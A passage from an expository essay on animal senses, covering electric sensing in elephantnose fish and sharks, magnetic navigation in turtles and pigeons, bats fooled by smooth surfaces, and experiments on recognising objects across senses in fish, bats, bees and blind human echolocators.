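When a nearby object distorts this field, the voltage changes on a patch of the fish's skin. Biologists call this change the object's *electric image*. In *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration*, Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023) explain that nothing in the fish focuses this image, so it is always blurred, and that its outline on the skin does not match the object's.

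Suppose a metal bead, a plastic bead and a midge larva, all the same size, lie at the same distance from the fish. Metal conducts electricity better than river water, so current converges on the metal bead. The pulse is stronger on the skin facing the bead and slightly weaker in a ring around that patch. Plastic hardly conducts, so current flows around the plastic bead, and the pulse is weaker at the centre and stronger in the ring.

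Like the metal, the larva conducts better than river water and strengthens the pulse. But its cells have thin insulating membranes with conducting fluid on both sides, so they act as capacitors, which briefly store electric charge. As the cells charge and discharge, they change the shape of the pulse as well as its strength, whereas metal and plastic change only its strength.

The fish can judge distance from the blur of an object's image, but not by timing an echo, because the field reaches the object and the skin at practically the same moment. The edges of the image get softer as the object gets farther away. For most objects, the steepest slope of the image divided by its peak height depends on distance, not on size, shape or material. The fish can therefore tell a small object nearby from a larger one farther off, even if both change the voltage by the same amount.

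Active electric sensing works only at very short range. In the simplest model, where the fish and the object are both small compared with the gap between them, the fish's field weakens with the cube of the distance to the object, and the object's distortion of that field weakens with the cube of the distance back to the skin. Doubling the distance leaves one sixty-fourth of the signal. A real fish is long and comes close to the things it inspects, so its signal falls off less steeply, but still far more steeply than an echo.

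Skeels and colleagues put the range of active electrolocation at about one fish length, and *Active electrolocation of objects in weakly electric fish* (1999) puts it at less than 12 centimetres. Behr and von der Emde, in *Weakly electric fish as models for underwater robots*, found that elephantnose fish could distinguish metal objects of different shapes only up to about three centimetres away. Large plastic or metal backgrounds did not hinder the fish, and moving backgrounds, such as water plants, even helped. So at close range the fish can separate an object from its background despite the blur in the electric image.

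### What a fish takes to be food

Gottwald and colleagues investigated whether elephantnose fish use capacitance to recognise prey. An object changes both the strength and the shape of the fish's electric pulse. Each change is ambiguous on its own, because it depends on the object's size and distance. But the two changes rise and fall together, so the ratio between them stays nearly constant for a given kind of object. Gottwald and colleagues call this ratio *electric colour*, because animals with colour vision similarly compare the signals from different receptors.

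Researchers placed animals and plants of various sizes near an electric fish and recorded its electric pulses close to its skin. When they plotted the change in the pulses' shape against the change in their strength, the results fell along five lines, one each for electric fish, other fish, water plants, chironomid midge larvae (the fish's main food) and other insect larvae. Changing the distance, or moving the recording from the chin to the side of the head, made little difference.

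Gottwald and colleagues then buried single items in sand. Three fish ate every midge larva they detected, whether it was large or small and whether it lay one or five millimetres deep. They mostly left plant stems and metal rods alone. A larva also smells, however, so in a second experiment five fish encountered electronic components and other small artificial objects:

| Item | Share that the fish took into their mouths |
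|---|---|
| Real midge larvae | 93–100% |
| Capacitors with the electric colour of midge larvae | 60–75% |
| Resistors with the electric colour of other insect larvae | 25–38% |
| Plastic and carbon particles | None |

The resistors had an electric colour only because their metal and plastic casings added a little capacitance.

The fish's preference for real larvae over capacitors suggests that it also uses smell or some other cue. Still, it sucks up most of the capacitors it finds, so it relies heavily on capacitance. This works well in a river because the sand and stones around a larva change only the pulse's strength. Capacitance therefore separates the living body from its background at roughly the boundary a biologist would draw. But capacitance isn't unique to living tissue, so the fish isn't detecting life itself. Nor is it detecting agents, since a water plant also has an electric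 colour.

Like the African elephantnose fish, the South American electric fish *Eigenmannia* can detect capacitance. South American electric fish evolved their electric sense independently, and some, including *Eigenmannia*, produce a continuous wave instead of separate pulses. *Capacitance detection in the wave-type electric fish Eigenmannia during active electrolocation* (von der Emde, 1998) found that objects with resistance alone mainly changed the strength of the signal, while capacitive objects also changed its timing and waveform. Von der Emde proposed that *Eigenmannia* detects capacitance by measuring timing, whereas the African fish measure the shape of the pulse. If so, a way of detecting capacitance evolved twice, but this is only modest evidence for convergence because both groups have the same kind of sense and live in fresh water.

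Elephantnose fish can recognise three-dimensional shapes, but researchers haven't found any feature of a single electric image that identifies an object's shape. The fish seem to work out shape by moving. They swim back and forth beside an unfamiliar object, touch it with the chin, wriggle on the spot or circle it at a fixed distance, and the electric image on their skin changes in a way that depends on the object's shape. When researchers silenced the electric organ, the fish stopped making some of these movements. Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023), in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, tested the idea by training fish on a shape task and then altering the space they had to move in. A full list of the fish's sensors would therefore not show what the fish can distinguish, because part of the information comes from how it moves.

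An object that conducts electricity exactly as well as the surrounding water leaves the fish's electric field undisturbed. Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017), in *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, made such objects from agarose, a jelly, and coloured them red. The fish could see a red sphere or cross a centimetre behind a gate, but their electric sense detected only water, so the two senses gave different counts of the objects in front of them. At short range the fish tend to rely on the electric sense over vision, and they become worse at telling the visible shapes apart.

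### Sharks and buried flatfish

Sharks and rays use jelly-filled canals in the skin, called the ampullae of Lorenzini, to detect electric fields that other things produce. They do not sense objects with an electric organ of their own. Kalmijn (1971) showed in *The Electric Sense of Sharks and Rays* that they use the ampullae to find food. A living flatfish produces a weak electric field in seawater, mostly from around its head. When a hungry small-spotted catshark passed within about 15 centimetres of a plaice buried in sand, it turned sharply, sucked the sand away and seized the fish.

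The shark might have smelled the plaice or felt it breathing, so Kalmijn tested these explanations in turn. He put a plaice in a chamber made of agar jelly, which let electric fields through but hid the fish and carried its scent away through an outlet tube. The sharks dug above the chamber as before, directly over the plaice's head. When he replaced the plaice with pieces of dead whiting, the sharks ignored the chamber and searched at the end of the outlet tube, where the smell came out. He then put the plaice back and covered the chamber with a plastic film a hundredth of a millimetre thick, which blocked the electric field but could hardly have blocked much movement. The sharks swam close by and did not respond.

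Finally, Kalmijn replaced the plaice with two buried electrodes, five centimetres apart, which passed a current about as strong as a plaice's. The sharks and rays attacked the electrodes as though they were prey. When he laid a piece of whiting nearby, its smell aroused them, but they usually swam past it to dig up the electrodes. He ran only two or three sessions of most tests, but the results were all or nothing. A session counted as positive only if five or six animals made at least 20 well-aimed attacks between them, and as negative only if they made no definite attack.

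The electrodes also show how this sense might group things. A person looking at the uncovered electrodes would count two objects, but the sharks dug as they would for one plaice. This grouping is reasonable because current has to flow out at one place and in at another, so a single source always has at least two poles. What the shark senses also need not have the outline of a fish. If the field comes mainly from the head, the shark may know roughly where the plaice is without sensing where its tail ends.

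A passive electric sense misses anything that produces no field, including stones, which the elephantnose fish can detect. Gottwald and colleagues note that prey can partly hide from a passive sense by freezing, breathing more slowly or covering their body openings, all of which weaken their fields. Prey can't hide from an elephantnose fish this way, because they can't readily change the capacitance of their tissues. Sharks can also detect people's fields. Kalmijn measured fields a metre away from men standing in a seawater tank, and the strongest were about twice as strong as the weakest field that had slowed a ray's heartbeat in an earlier experiment.

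### Directions and places in a magnetic field

The Earth's magnetic field resembles that of a bar magnet. Its lines leave the planet in the southern hemisphere and curve round to re-enter in the northern. An animal can use the field as a compass to hold a direction, or to get information about where it is. Lohmann, Goforth and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*, call the second use a magnetic map, without assuming that the animal has anything like a chart in its head.

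Two properties of the field vary with position. *Inclination* is the angle at which the field lines meet the ground, from zero at the magnetic equator to 90 degrees at the magnetic poles. For an ideal bar magnet:

tan(inclination) = 2 × tan(magnetic latitude)

At a magnetic latitude of 30 degrees, the inclination is about 49 degrees, and it increases by just over one degree for every 111 kilometres travelled towards the pole. Newts can detect a change of half a degree, which at this latitude corresponds to about 50 kilometres. *Intensity*, the strength of the field, runs from about 25 to 65 microteslas and is generally greatest near the poles. Intensity and inclination vary in slightly different directions, so an animal that senses both can distinguish places that it would confuse if it sensed only one.

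Young loggerhead turtles use both. They hatch in Florida and spend several years in a circular system of warm currents in the North Atlantic, where swimming the wrong way can carry them into fatally cold water. Researchers tethered hatchlings in a tank surrounded by electric coils and reproduced the magnetic fields of distant places. The hatchlings swam roughly south in a field with the inclination found at the northern edge of the current system, and north-east in one with the inclination found at the southern edge. They also responded differently to the fields of two places at the same latitude on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They had never been in the sea, so they seem to have inherited these responses.

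Older turtles learn particular places. Researchers caught young green turtles at their feeding grounds in Florida and exposed them to the magnetic field of a site 337 kilometres to the north. The turtles swam south, as if to get home. In the field of a site equally far to the south, they swam north. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery* (2025) describes a more direct test of learning, in which Kayla Goforth and her colleagues repeatedly fed captive loggerheads in the magnetic field of one ocean location and withheld food in the field of another. Later, in the fields where they had eaten, the turtles raised their heads, opened their mouths, flapped their flippers and spun, as captive loggerheads do when they expect food, so they had learned to associate food with a particular magnetic field.

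These turtles treat locations with the same combination of magnetic inclination and intensity as the same place. The turtles in the tank behaved as if they were hundreds of kilometres away, though they never left Florida. The Earth's field also drifts over the years, so the location with a given combination moves. If a turtle relied on that combination alone, it would eventually look for its feeding ground in the wrong part of the sea. The places a turtle picks out also need not have sharp edges, since the field changes gradually from one to the next.

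Earth's magnetic field is a very poor source of information about bodies. Its intensity changes by about 40 microteslas over the roughly 10,000 kilometres between the equator and the poles, or about four millionths of a microtesla per metre. Flesh, wood and most stone barely disturb it, so a turtle could swim past a jellyfish, a boulder or another turtle without encountering a magnetic difference it could plausibly detect. A magnetic sense can distinguish directions and places, but on present evidence no animal uses one to single out bodies.

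Iron is an exception, because deposits of magnetic minerals in the Earth's crust produce local irregularities in the magnetic field. Lohmann and colleagues suggest that some animals may learn these as landmarks. Most of the irregularities are no more than one per cent of the field and weaken quickly with distance, so they matter more to an animal crawling over the seabed than to one swimming far above it. A magnetic sense would be better at finding objects if more of them contained iron. People use magnetometers to find shipwrecks and buried pipes.

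### How animals might detect magnetism

Nobody has conclusively identified the cells that detect magnetism in animals. *Multimodal imaging reveals no evidence for magnetite-based magnetoreceptors in the mole-rat eye* lists three explanations that have some experimental support:

- **Radical pairs.** Light striking a protein in the eye creates two molecules with unpaired electrons, and the magnetic field affects the chemical reactions that follow. The leading candidate in birds is a protein called cryptochrome 4.
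- **Magnetite.** Tiny crystals of this magnetic iron mineral turn or pull as the field changes. Some bacteria contain chains of magnetite that work as miniature compasses, but as the title of the mole-rat study indicates, its search of the animal's eye found no receptors of this kind.
- **Induction.** An animal that moves through a magnetic field generates a small voltage in its own body, which sensitive electroreceptors could pick up.

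Radio waves can help distinguish between the two mechanisms, because they can disturb radical pairs at strengths that should leave magnetite crystals largely unaffected. *Brain and Immune System Part II* reports that radio frequencies of 75 to 85 megahertz can disrupt the magnetic compass of night-migrating songbirds, which favours radical pairs. In the turtle experiments, according to UNC-Chapel Hill, radio-frequency fields disrupted the compass but had no effect on the map. The turtles could no longer orient themselves, but they still recognised the magnetic fields where they had eaten. Goforth concluded that the compass and the map probably depend on different mechanisms. If she is right, turtles have two magnetic senses, one for directions and one for places.

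Pigeons may sense magnetic fields by induction. In *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain* (2025), Nordmann, Balay and colleagues searched the whole brain for cells that respond to magnetic fields instead of starting from a favoured organ. Smithsonian magazine's *Pigeons Rely on the Earth's Magnetic Field to Navigate* reports that the team exposed 13 pigeons, one at a time, to a rotating magnetic field for a little over an hour, then used genetic markers to find nerve cells that had been active. One area that responded receives signals from the inner ear's balance organs. It also responded in darkness, which radical pairs created by light cannot explain. The inner ear's fluid-filled canals also contain cells with the molecular equipment to detect small voltages.

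The recordings by Nordmann and colleagues are good evidence that magnetic fields affect the pigeon's inner ear, but weaker evidence that pigeons navigate with it, because the team measured brain activity rather than homing. They used a rotating field, which induces voltages even in a bird that keeps still, so their method was especially likely to reveal an induction sensor if one existed. The result does not rule out a second mechanism outside the inner ear. David Keays, who led the research, proposes that pigeons have both a "dark compass" in the inner ear and a light-dependent one in the visual system, according to *Elusive sensory organ* (2025), a statement from the IMP, the Vienna institute where he began the work.

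Induction would also allow sharks to use one organ for two different purposes. A shark swimming at one metre per second across a magnetic field of 40 microteslas generates an electric field of about 40 microvolts per metre. *Navigation by Induction-Based Magnetoreception in Elasmobranch Fishes* cites experiments in which smooth dogfish, a small shark, oriented themselves in electric fields of only 2 microvolts per metre. The nerves from the ampullae respond to changing signals rather than a steady voltage, but the shark's head swings from side to side as it swims, which would make the voltage change.

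Researchers have not agreed that sharks use their electric sense to find a heading, and *Shark preferences* mentions magnetite as the rival explanation. If they do, the ampullae of Lorenzini can both single out a plaice at 15 centimetres and give a heading in the open ocean. We could not then tell from an animal's sensor alone whether it was picking out a body or a direction.

The table compares the senses by what they measure and what they allow an animal to pick out.

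| Sense | Physical quantity | What it can individuate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echolocation | Delay, strength and spectrum of the returning call | Solid objects at a distance, and insects by their wingbeats | Colour and print, smooth surfaces that deflect the call, and things lying flat against a background |
| Active electric sense | Changes in the strength and shape of the fish's own signal at its skin | Nearby bodies, including those with the capacitance of living tissue | Objects that conduct exactly like the water, and almost everything more than a body length away |
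| Passive electric sense | Voltage differences in the water from outside sources | Sources of electric fields, such as a buried flatfish | Stones and other objects that produce no field, and prey that weakens its own field |
| Magnetic sense | Direction, inclination and intensity of the Earth's field | Directions and places | Nearly all bodies, except strongly magnetic ones close by |

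## Experiments on whether different senses find the same objects

Bats have eyes as well as sonar, and elephantnose fish have eyes as well as an electric sense. Biologists can therefore test whether two very different senses lead an animal to the same object. Some have looked for objects that fool one sense, to find out whether another sense corrects the mistake. Others have taught animals to recognise an object with one sense and then tested whether they recognise it with another.

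### Plates that bats take for water

Stefan Greif and Björn Siemers, of the Max Planck Institute for Ornithology in Germany, placed a smooth plate and a textured plate in a large flight room and watched bats fly over them in weak red light. In the main test, which used metal plates, all 24 bats tried to drink from the smooth plate and ignored the textured one, according to Atlas Obscura's *Echolocation and Its Discontents*. Bats also tried to drink from plastic and wooden plates, though some tried the wood a little less often. Greif and Siemers then tested one bat from each of 11 more species on the metal plate, and all 11 tried to drink. The tests covered 15 species from three families in total, according to the Max Planck Society's *Ears tuned to water* (2010).

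A smooth surface reflects sound as a mirror reflects light. When a bat flies low over a pond, most of each call bounces away from the bat, and only the patch of water directly below returns a strong echo. Rough ground scatters some of the call in every direction, so the bat hears echoes from all over the ground.

Whether a surface is smooth depends on the wavelength. A bat call at 50 kilohertz has a wavelength of about seven millimetres, and bumps much smaller than that hardly scatter it. Visible light has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so a metal plate that scatters light and looks dull to a person can still reflect a bat's call as a mirror reflects light. In nature, still water is practically the only large surface smooth enough to reflect calls this way, so a bat that treats every such surface as water will seldom be wrong.

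The plates did not look, smell or feel like water, but the bats kept trying to drink from them. A Schreiber's bat tried up to a hundred times in ten minutes. In complete darkness, the number of attempts rose from 100 to 160, which suggests that the sight of the plate had discouraged the bats a little. Some bats landed on the plate by accident, took off, flew a few rounds and tried to drink from it again. Greif and Siemers also put the plate on a garden table. Bats flew through the open air under the table, which a pond would not have beneath it, and then still tried to drink from the top.

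Bats don't have to learn this response. According to National Geographic, Greif and Siemers took six bats of one species from a cave before the bats could fly and raised them indoors. These bats had never encountered a pond or a river, but they tried to drink from a smooth plate the first time they came across one.

Greif (2015), in *Sensory Ecology of Bats around Bodies of Water*, let bats find water in a particular place and then removed the echo pattern that marks a smooth surface. He did this in a laboratory in Bulgaria and in a desert in Israel. The bats did not try to drink there, so neither remembering the place nor smelling water was enough to make them try.

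Greif suspected that wild bats would eventually give up on a false pond, because they know other places to drink. Russo, Cistrone and Jones (2012), in *Sensory Ecology of Water Detection by Bats*, tested this at three sites in the mountains of central Italy where hundreds of bats drink from cattle troughs every night. At each site they laid a sheet of transparent Perspex just above part of the water and filmed the bats for an hour starting at dusk. On another night they covered the other part instead.

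The 299 bats at the Perspex made 1,484 attempts to drink, about five each. The 287 bats at the open water made 407, about 1.4 each. The bats belonged to 11 species. About as many bats went to the Perspex as to the water, so they apparently could not tell the two apart before touching them.

To test whether the bats had noticed that the Perspex was odd and gone down to investigate, Russo and his colleagues compared the calls of one species, the barbastelle, during 15 approaches to Perspex and 15 to water. They found no difference. They also tried black Perspex, which the researchers could easily tell from the water even in dim light, and it did not deter the bats.

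Failing to get a drink did change the bats' behaviour. One bat tried the Perspex 45 times, but most made fewer than ten attempts before leaving or moving to the open water. Touch alone can't have been enough to stop them, because they touched the Perspex each time and came back two or three seconds later. Russo and colleagues conclude that the missing reward eventually outweighed the echoes. But the bats may have given up on the Perspex without recognising that it wasn't water.

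The bats located the smooth plate where the experimenters did and differed from them only about what it was. They dipped over it and ignored the rough plate, so their sonar distinguished the same two plates that a person would see.

### Walls that bats take for gaps

When the same kind of plate stands upright, bats can fail to detect it. In *Acoustic mirrors as sensory traps for bats* (2017), Greif, Zsebők and colleagues stood a smooth metal plate, 1.2 metres by 2 metres, against a wall in a dark flight room. Within 15 minutes, 19 of the 21 greater mouse-eared bats had hit it at least once, and none had tried to drink from it. When the plate lay on the floor, no bat collided with it and 13 tried to drink, according to the Max Planck Society's *Glass fronts can be acoustic illusions for bats* (2017).

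A bat that flies towards an upright plate at a shallow angle gets no echo from it, because every call bounces away. The wall around the plate does return echoes, so the plate is a silent patch, just as an open window would be. A strong echo comes straight back only when the bat is beside the plate, and by then the bat may have no time to turn.

The bats avoided a collision in only about a third of their approaches. When they did, they had spent longer in front of the plate and made more calls than the bats that hit it. They needed more echoes to correct the mistake, at least some of them from the right position, but they didn't need another sense.

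The bats flew too slowly in the flight room to hurt themselves, but people have found dead and injured bats below glass buildings. Greif and his colleagues also put up vertical plastic plates near bat colonies in the wild and filmed bats colliding with them (Thompson, 2017, *Why bats crash into windows*). A person looking at such a plate sees a solid object that the bat briefly misses. People make a similar mistake when they walk into a clean glass door.

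A bat can also detect an object without treating it as an obstacle. In *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus* (2020), bats flew down a corridor blocked by objects of different widths and echo strengths. They crashed into large walls that returned only weak echoes. The bats' calls suggested that they had detected these walls, so a test of hearing alone would have missed the failure. Large walls normally return strong echoes, so this combination was probably new to the bats.

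### How a moth disappears on bark

Smooth surfaces help bats find some things, such as an insect on a still pond. The water reflects calls away from the bat, while the insect sends an echo back. On a rough surface, the bat has to pick the insect's echo out of many others.

Clare and Holderied (2015), in *Acoustic shadows help gleaning bats find prey*, measured how much the surface under a moth affects how well echoes reveal it. They placed moth specimens on slate, a leaf, limestone and bark, and recorded the echoes from many angles. They then combined the recordings into images, much as a CT scanner combines X-rays, and compared each image with one of the same surface without a moth.

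The moth's *acoustic shadow* was a better clue to its presence than its own echo. The shadow is a patch where the surface's usual echo is missing because the moth blocks sound from reaching it. It was strong on slate and on the leaf but much fainter on rough surfaces such as bark. Clare and Holderied call this effect acoustic camouflage and suggest that bats search for a break in the surface rather than for the shape of a moth. That would make sense, because moths vary in shape much more than a smooth leaf does.

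A single echo was seldom enough to reveal the moth. The moth made no significant difference to the loudness of the echo at any angle on any surface. It significantly lengthened the echo in only nine of 28 comparisons, five of them on slate. An animal that combined echoes from many angles would be much better at detecting the moth. This may be why the tropical American bat *Micronycteris microtis* hovers in front of a leaf and scans it from several positions before taking a motionless insect. Clare and Holderied tested no live bats, so they showed what information is available to a bat but not what information it uses.

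Whether a resting moth stands out from its background depends on both the background and the sense. A grey moth on grey slate would be hard to see but would cast a strong acoustic shadow. A white moth on dark bark would be easy to see but might be very hard to find by sonar.

Echoes can also reveal parts of an object that are hidden from sight. In *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations*, Teshima, Mogi and colleagues (2024) trained Japanese house bats to walk towards a small plastic dome with one hole in the front and another in the back. They then had three bats choose 15 times each between this dome and a copy missing its back half, under long-wavelength red light to limit the bats' vision. The two domes looked very similar from the front, but the bats chose the original every time.

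A simulation of the echoes suggests that the bats relied on a delayed echo. Part of the call enters the front hole, reflects off the inside of the back wall and returns about a millisecond after the echo from the front. A dome with no back half does not produce this later echo. But when the other dome differed only in having its back hole plugged, the bats chose the original just 56 per cent of the time, close to chance. So a bat facing the dome can detect that it has a back, which a person looking from the same place could not see, but it does not perceive the dome's whole shape.

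### Testing one sense with another

In 1688, the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Biologists now test similar questions in animals. When an animal recognises an object through one sense after learning it only through another, they call this *cross-modal recognition*.

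An animal that finds food beside a ball could learn that a certain echo means food and, separately, that a certain sight does, without ever connecting the two. If it learns the ball by echo alone and then picks it out by sight at the first opportunity, it must have connected the echo and the sight somehow. A convincing test has to block the first sense completely and rule out smell and other cues. It also has to give no reward for correct choices, because otherwise the animal could learn the task during the test.

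Apes were among the first animals other than humans to pass such tests. In 1970, Davenport and Rogers let chimpanzees and orangutans look at an object and then feel for its match among two hidden ones, according to Carducci and colleagues (2018). Because an ape's sight and touch are much like a person's, tests on animals with less familiar senses or very small brains are better evidence of whether recognition depends on particular senses or a large brain.

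### Vision and the electric sense in one fish

Sarah Schumacher, Gerhard von der Emde and two colleagues tested ten elephantnose fish, as the University of Bonn's *Small brain* (2016) describes. Each fish chose between two chambers, with a sphere behind one opening and a cuboid behind the other, and received insect larvae if it swam towards the correct object. Fish that had learned the object by sight later recognised it with their electric sense, although they had never perceived it electrically. Fish that had learned it with their electric sense could also recognise it by sight.

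To test the electric sense, the experimenters switched off the lights. To test vision, they used objects that the electric sense could not detect. In the follow-up study with the red jelly shapes, Schumacher and colleagues trained 18 more fish to choose a sphere three centimetres wide over a cross or a cuboid, and controlled the senses during training as well:

| Senses available | Objects | How the experimenters blocked the other sense |
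|---|---|---|
| Vision and the electric sense | Aluminium | They left both senses free |
| Vision only | Red agarose jelly | The jelly conducted electricity as well as the tank water did |
| Vision only, after surgery | Red agarose jelly | They also cut the nerve connection to the electric organ |
| Electric sense only | Aluminium inside black cotton hoods | The hoods all had the same outer shape and let electric current through |

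The hoods also stopped the fish from using the lateral line, a row of organs that detect movements of the water. A fish passed training once it chose correctly in more than 75 per cent of trials on three consecutive days. Guessing would give 50 per cent. All 18 fish passed. Those with both senses took 12.5 days on average, and intact fish with only vision took 31.5.

When the two senses disagreed about an object within about two centimetres, the fish in the 2016 study relied on the electric sense and behaved as if they could not see it. For more distant objects, they relied mainly on their eyes. Von der Emde's team concluded that the fish's brain gives more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at that distance.

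The physics of the two senses makes this plausible. Skeels and colleagues point out that an elephantnose fish cannot see details less than about three degrees apart. From ten centimetres away, a three-centimetre sphere spans about 17 degrees, nearly six times the smallest detail the fish can see. The visual image is coarse, but still better than the electric image, which is extremely faint at that distance.

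Experiments with landmarks gave less clear results than those with single objects. *Sensory influence on navigation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii* (2017) describes fish that learned to navigate by landmarks they could see. These fish could also use landmarks they could only sense electrically, but less efficiently. Fish that had only electrical landmarks from the start never learned the task. The study suggests that the electric sense has too short a range. A fish that detects a landmark only when almost touching it may recognize the landmark but have trouble relating it to anything else in the tank, and so have little idea of its own location.

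### Dolphins and fruit bats

Dolphins can match objects across vision and echolocation. In tests of this ability, a dolphin examines a sample with one sense and then has to pick out the same object with the other. Experimenters can hide an object from its eyes behind a screen that blocks light but lets sound through. *Object recognition via echoes* (Teng, Danforth and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which dolphins matched objects without first learning which echo went with which sight. They did so regardless of how the experimenters gave rewards. This matters because a dolphin given fish only for correct answers could gradually memorise the pairs without noticing that the objects had the same shape.

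Results for fruit bats are more mixed. Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, found that the bats could classify objects by echolocation and then recognise them by sight. But when the bats could use both senses to tell a triangle from a cylinder, they used only vision. In total darkness they could no longer do the task.

The fruit bats may have failed because they learned how the objects looked and never attended to the echoes, which they didn't need. A triangle and a cylinder could still sound different to them. If so, how an animal learns about an object affects whether it can later find that object with another sense. A bat that learns an object by sonar cannot rely on sight, and it may form a description that it can use with both senses.

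In flight, Danilovich and Yovel's bats gave more weight to vision when deciding where to go, and more to echolocation when approaching an obstacle. Insect-eating bats may gain from a similar division of labour. In *It's not black or white*, Boonman, Bar-On and colleagues (2013) compared the range of the two senses in two species. Echolocation was better for detecting small insects, even before it was fully dark, while vision was better for detecting distant landscape. So for much of the night, the two senses detect different objects, because a midge is too small for the bat to see and a distant hillside is beyond the range of its calls.

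Fruit bats can be poor at finding objects by echolocation alone. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing*, bats that began their training in the dark failed to find a perch that stayed in one place, even over hundreds of trials. Other bats, which practised in the light before flying in the dark, seem to have flown largely from memory. When the experimenters moved the perch by 15 centimetres, the bats landed on it in only half the trials and aimed their sonar at its new position in only 5 per cent.

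### Bumblebees between touch, sight, scent and warmth

*Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, 2020) describes a test on bumblebees that is very close to Molyneux's. Some bees learned to tell cubes from spheres by touch in the dark, and others learned by sight, with a barrier that stopped them from touching the objects. Each group could then tell the objects apart with the other sense.

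Bees have tiny brains, so this kind of recognition doesn't require a brain as large as a mammal's. Solvi and her colleagues argue that it does require some internal record of the shape that isn't tied to one sense. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense*, Solvi warned that the result doesn't mean bees experience the world as people do. The result also doesn't show how detailed the record is, since a bee could pass the test by registering only that one object has corners and the other doesn't.

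Bumblebees can also learn patterns on flowers through other senses. A flower may have a ring of scent, or be warm in some places and cool in others. In earlier work, bees that learned a scent pattern then preferred flowers with a matching visual pattern.

Harrap, Lawson and colleagues, in *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, tested for the same kind of transfer between temperature and vision and found none. Bees that had learned which temperature pattern meant food showed no preference for the matching visual pattern, and bees that had learned the visual pattern showed no preference for the matching temperature pattern. The bees learned each kind of pattern without difficulty on its own, so a missing sense can't explain the result. Harrap and colleagues suggest that transfer may work only between senses that are strongly connected in the bee's brain.

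The bees could detect both the warm patches and the coloured patches, which had the same layout, but they did not treat one as a version of the other. An animal can therefore detect the same edges with two senses without noticing that they match.

### People who echolocate

Some blind people click their tongues and listen to the echoes to find out what is around them. Teng and colleagues tested whether these people can use the echoes to recognise an object by touch. They recruited five blind men, each with an estimated 10,000 hours or more of practice, and 13 sighted people with normal hearing. Everyone wore a blindfold.

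In each trial, the participant sat at a padded table and clicked at an object without touching it, usually for 30 to 90 seconds. The experimenter took the object away and, about five seconds later, put it back beside a different one. The participant then felt both and said which was the original. Participants were not told whether they had answered correctly. One set had 16 everyday objects, such as a coffee mug, a water bottle and a roll of packing tape. The other had 16 unfamiliar shapes built from toy bricks, all with the same weight, material and volume, so participants could tell them apart only by shape.

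| Participants | Everyday objects correct | Brick shapes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Blind echolocators | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| Sighted people | 57.0% | 54.4% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Three of these averages were reliably above that, but the sighted people's average with the brick shapes was not. The effect was small even for the experts, who averaged about 27 correct answers out of 48 with the brick shapes, when guessing would give 24. Only one of the five individually scored reliably better than chance on both sets. With so few people, the difference between the blind and sighted groups could also have been due to chance.

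To estimate how clear a picture the echoes had given, the researchers then briefly showed 22 sighted people blurred images of the brick shapes and gave them the same touch test. These people did about as well as the echolocators when the blur had a spread of about 2.5 degrees, which is a little more than the width of a thumb at arm's length. So the echoes gave a rough idea of the objects' shape.

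The slightly higher scores for everyday objects are harder to interpret because the experiment didn't separate the possible effects of material and familiarity. A mug and a roll of tape differ in material as well as shape, and participants may have recognised a hard or soft surface from its echo. They also already knew what a mug is like, which could have helped.

### What carries over and what does not

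The evidence is strongest for shape. The experiments with elephantnose fish and brick shapes are especially convincing because the objects in each test were made of the same material and differed only in shape. Evidence for size comes from an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy boxes usually feels heavier. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which blind echolocators also experienced this illusion, so the size they perceived from echoes affected how heavy an object felt in the hand. The experiment with landmarks suggests that position can also carry over between senses, though much less reliably when one sense has a very short range.

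These properties should carry over from one sense to another because an object's outline affects where light, sound and electric current go, and also where a hand meets resistance. Aristotle listed shape, size, number and movement among the properties that more than one sense can perceive, and contrasted them with properties such as colour, which only one sense can perceive.

The red of the agarose objects, for example, had no electrical counterpart. Nor does the electric colour that Gottwald and colleagues measured in midge larvae correspond to any particular visual colour. A fish could still learn that things with that electric colour usually look like small worms, but it would have to encounter the two together, whereas it can work out the visual outline of a sphere from the electrical one.

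The bumblebees' failure with warmth shows that this account is incomplete, because warm patches on a flower have shapes and positions just as coloured patches do. A property that two senses can both detect will carry over from one to the other only if the animal's brain can compare the two senses' signals.

An animal's recognition of what an object is, such as something to drink, transfers between senses less well than its recognition of the object's shape. Bats can see the difference between black Perspex and water, but this barely affected whether they tried to drink from the Perspex. Vision and echolocation both detected the same surface, but whether the bats treated it as water depended largely on echolocation.

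### One brain behind both senses

In each of these experiments, both senses belong to the same animal, which weakens them as evidence for convergence. In *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface* (2018), Zeymer, von der Emde and Wullimann traced the connections between two areas in the elephantnose fish's midbrain, one that receives signals from the eyes and one that receives them from the electric sense. They placed dye crystals in different parts of the visual area and saw where the dye ended up. The front of the visual area connects to the front of the electric area and the back to the back, while top and bottom are roughly reversed. The researchers propose that signals from one place in the fish's surroundings therefore meet at one place in its brain.

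If that is right, evolution has already largely made the two senses agree. The fish doesn't have to discover that an electric sphere and a visible sphere are the same object, just as a person doesn't have to discover that both eyes are looking at one cup. The two senses also serve the same needs. An elephantnose fish wants midge larvae whichever sense it finds them with, so it doesn't need the two senses to divide up the riverbed differently. Radio systems that learn from camera images have a related weakness as evidence, because the images determine what the systems learn to find.

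As in the tests with simulated echoes, the experimenters had also determined the objects' edges in advance, by presenting spheres, cubes and toy bricks that were each clearly separate from the background. Finding where one object ends and the next begins is harder with moths on bark, and in that case the boundaries did depend on which sense was used.

Schumacher and colleagues came close to comparing separate observers. One group of fish learned with only their eyes and another with only their electric sense, and both groups learned to distinguish the sphere from the other shapes. But all the fish belonged to one species, and the experimenters had chosen the distinction for them by putting food behind the sphere.

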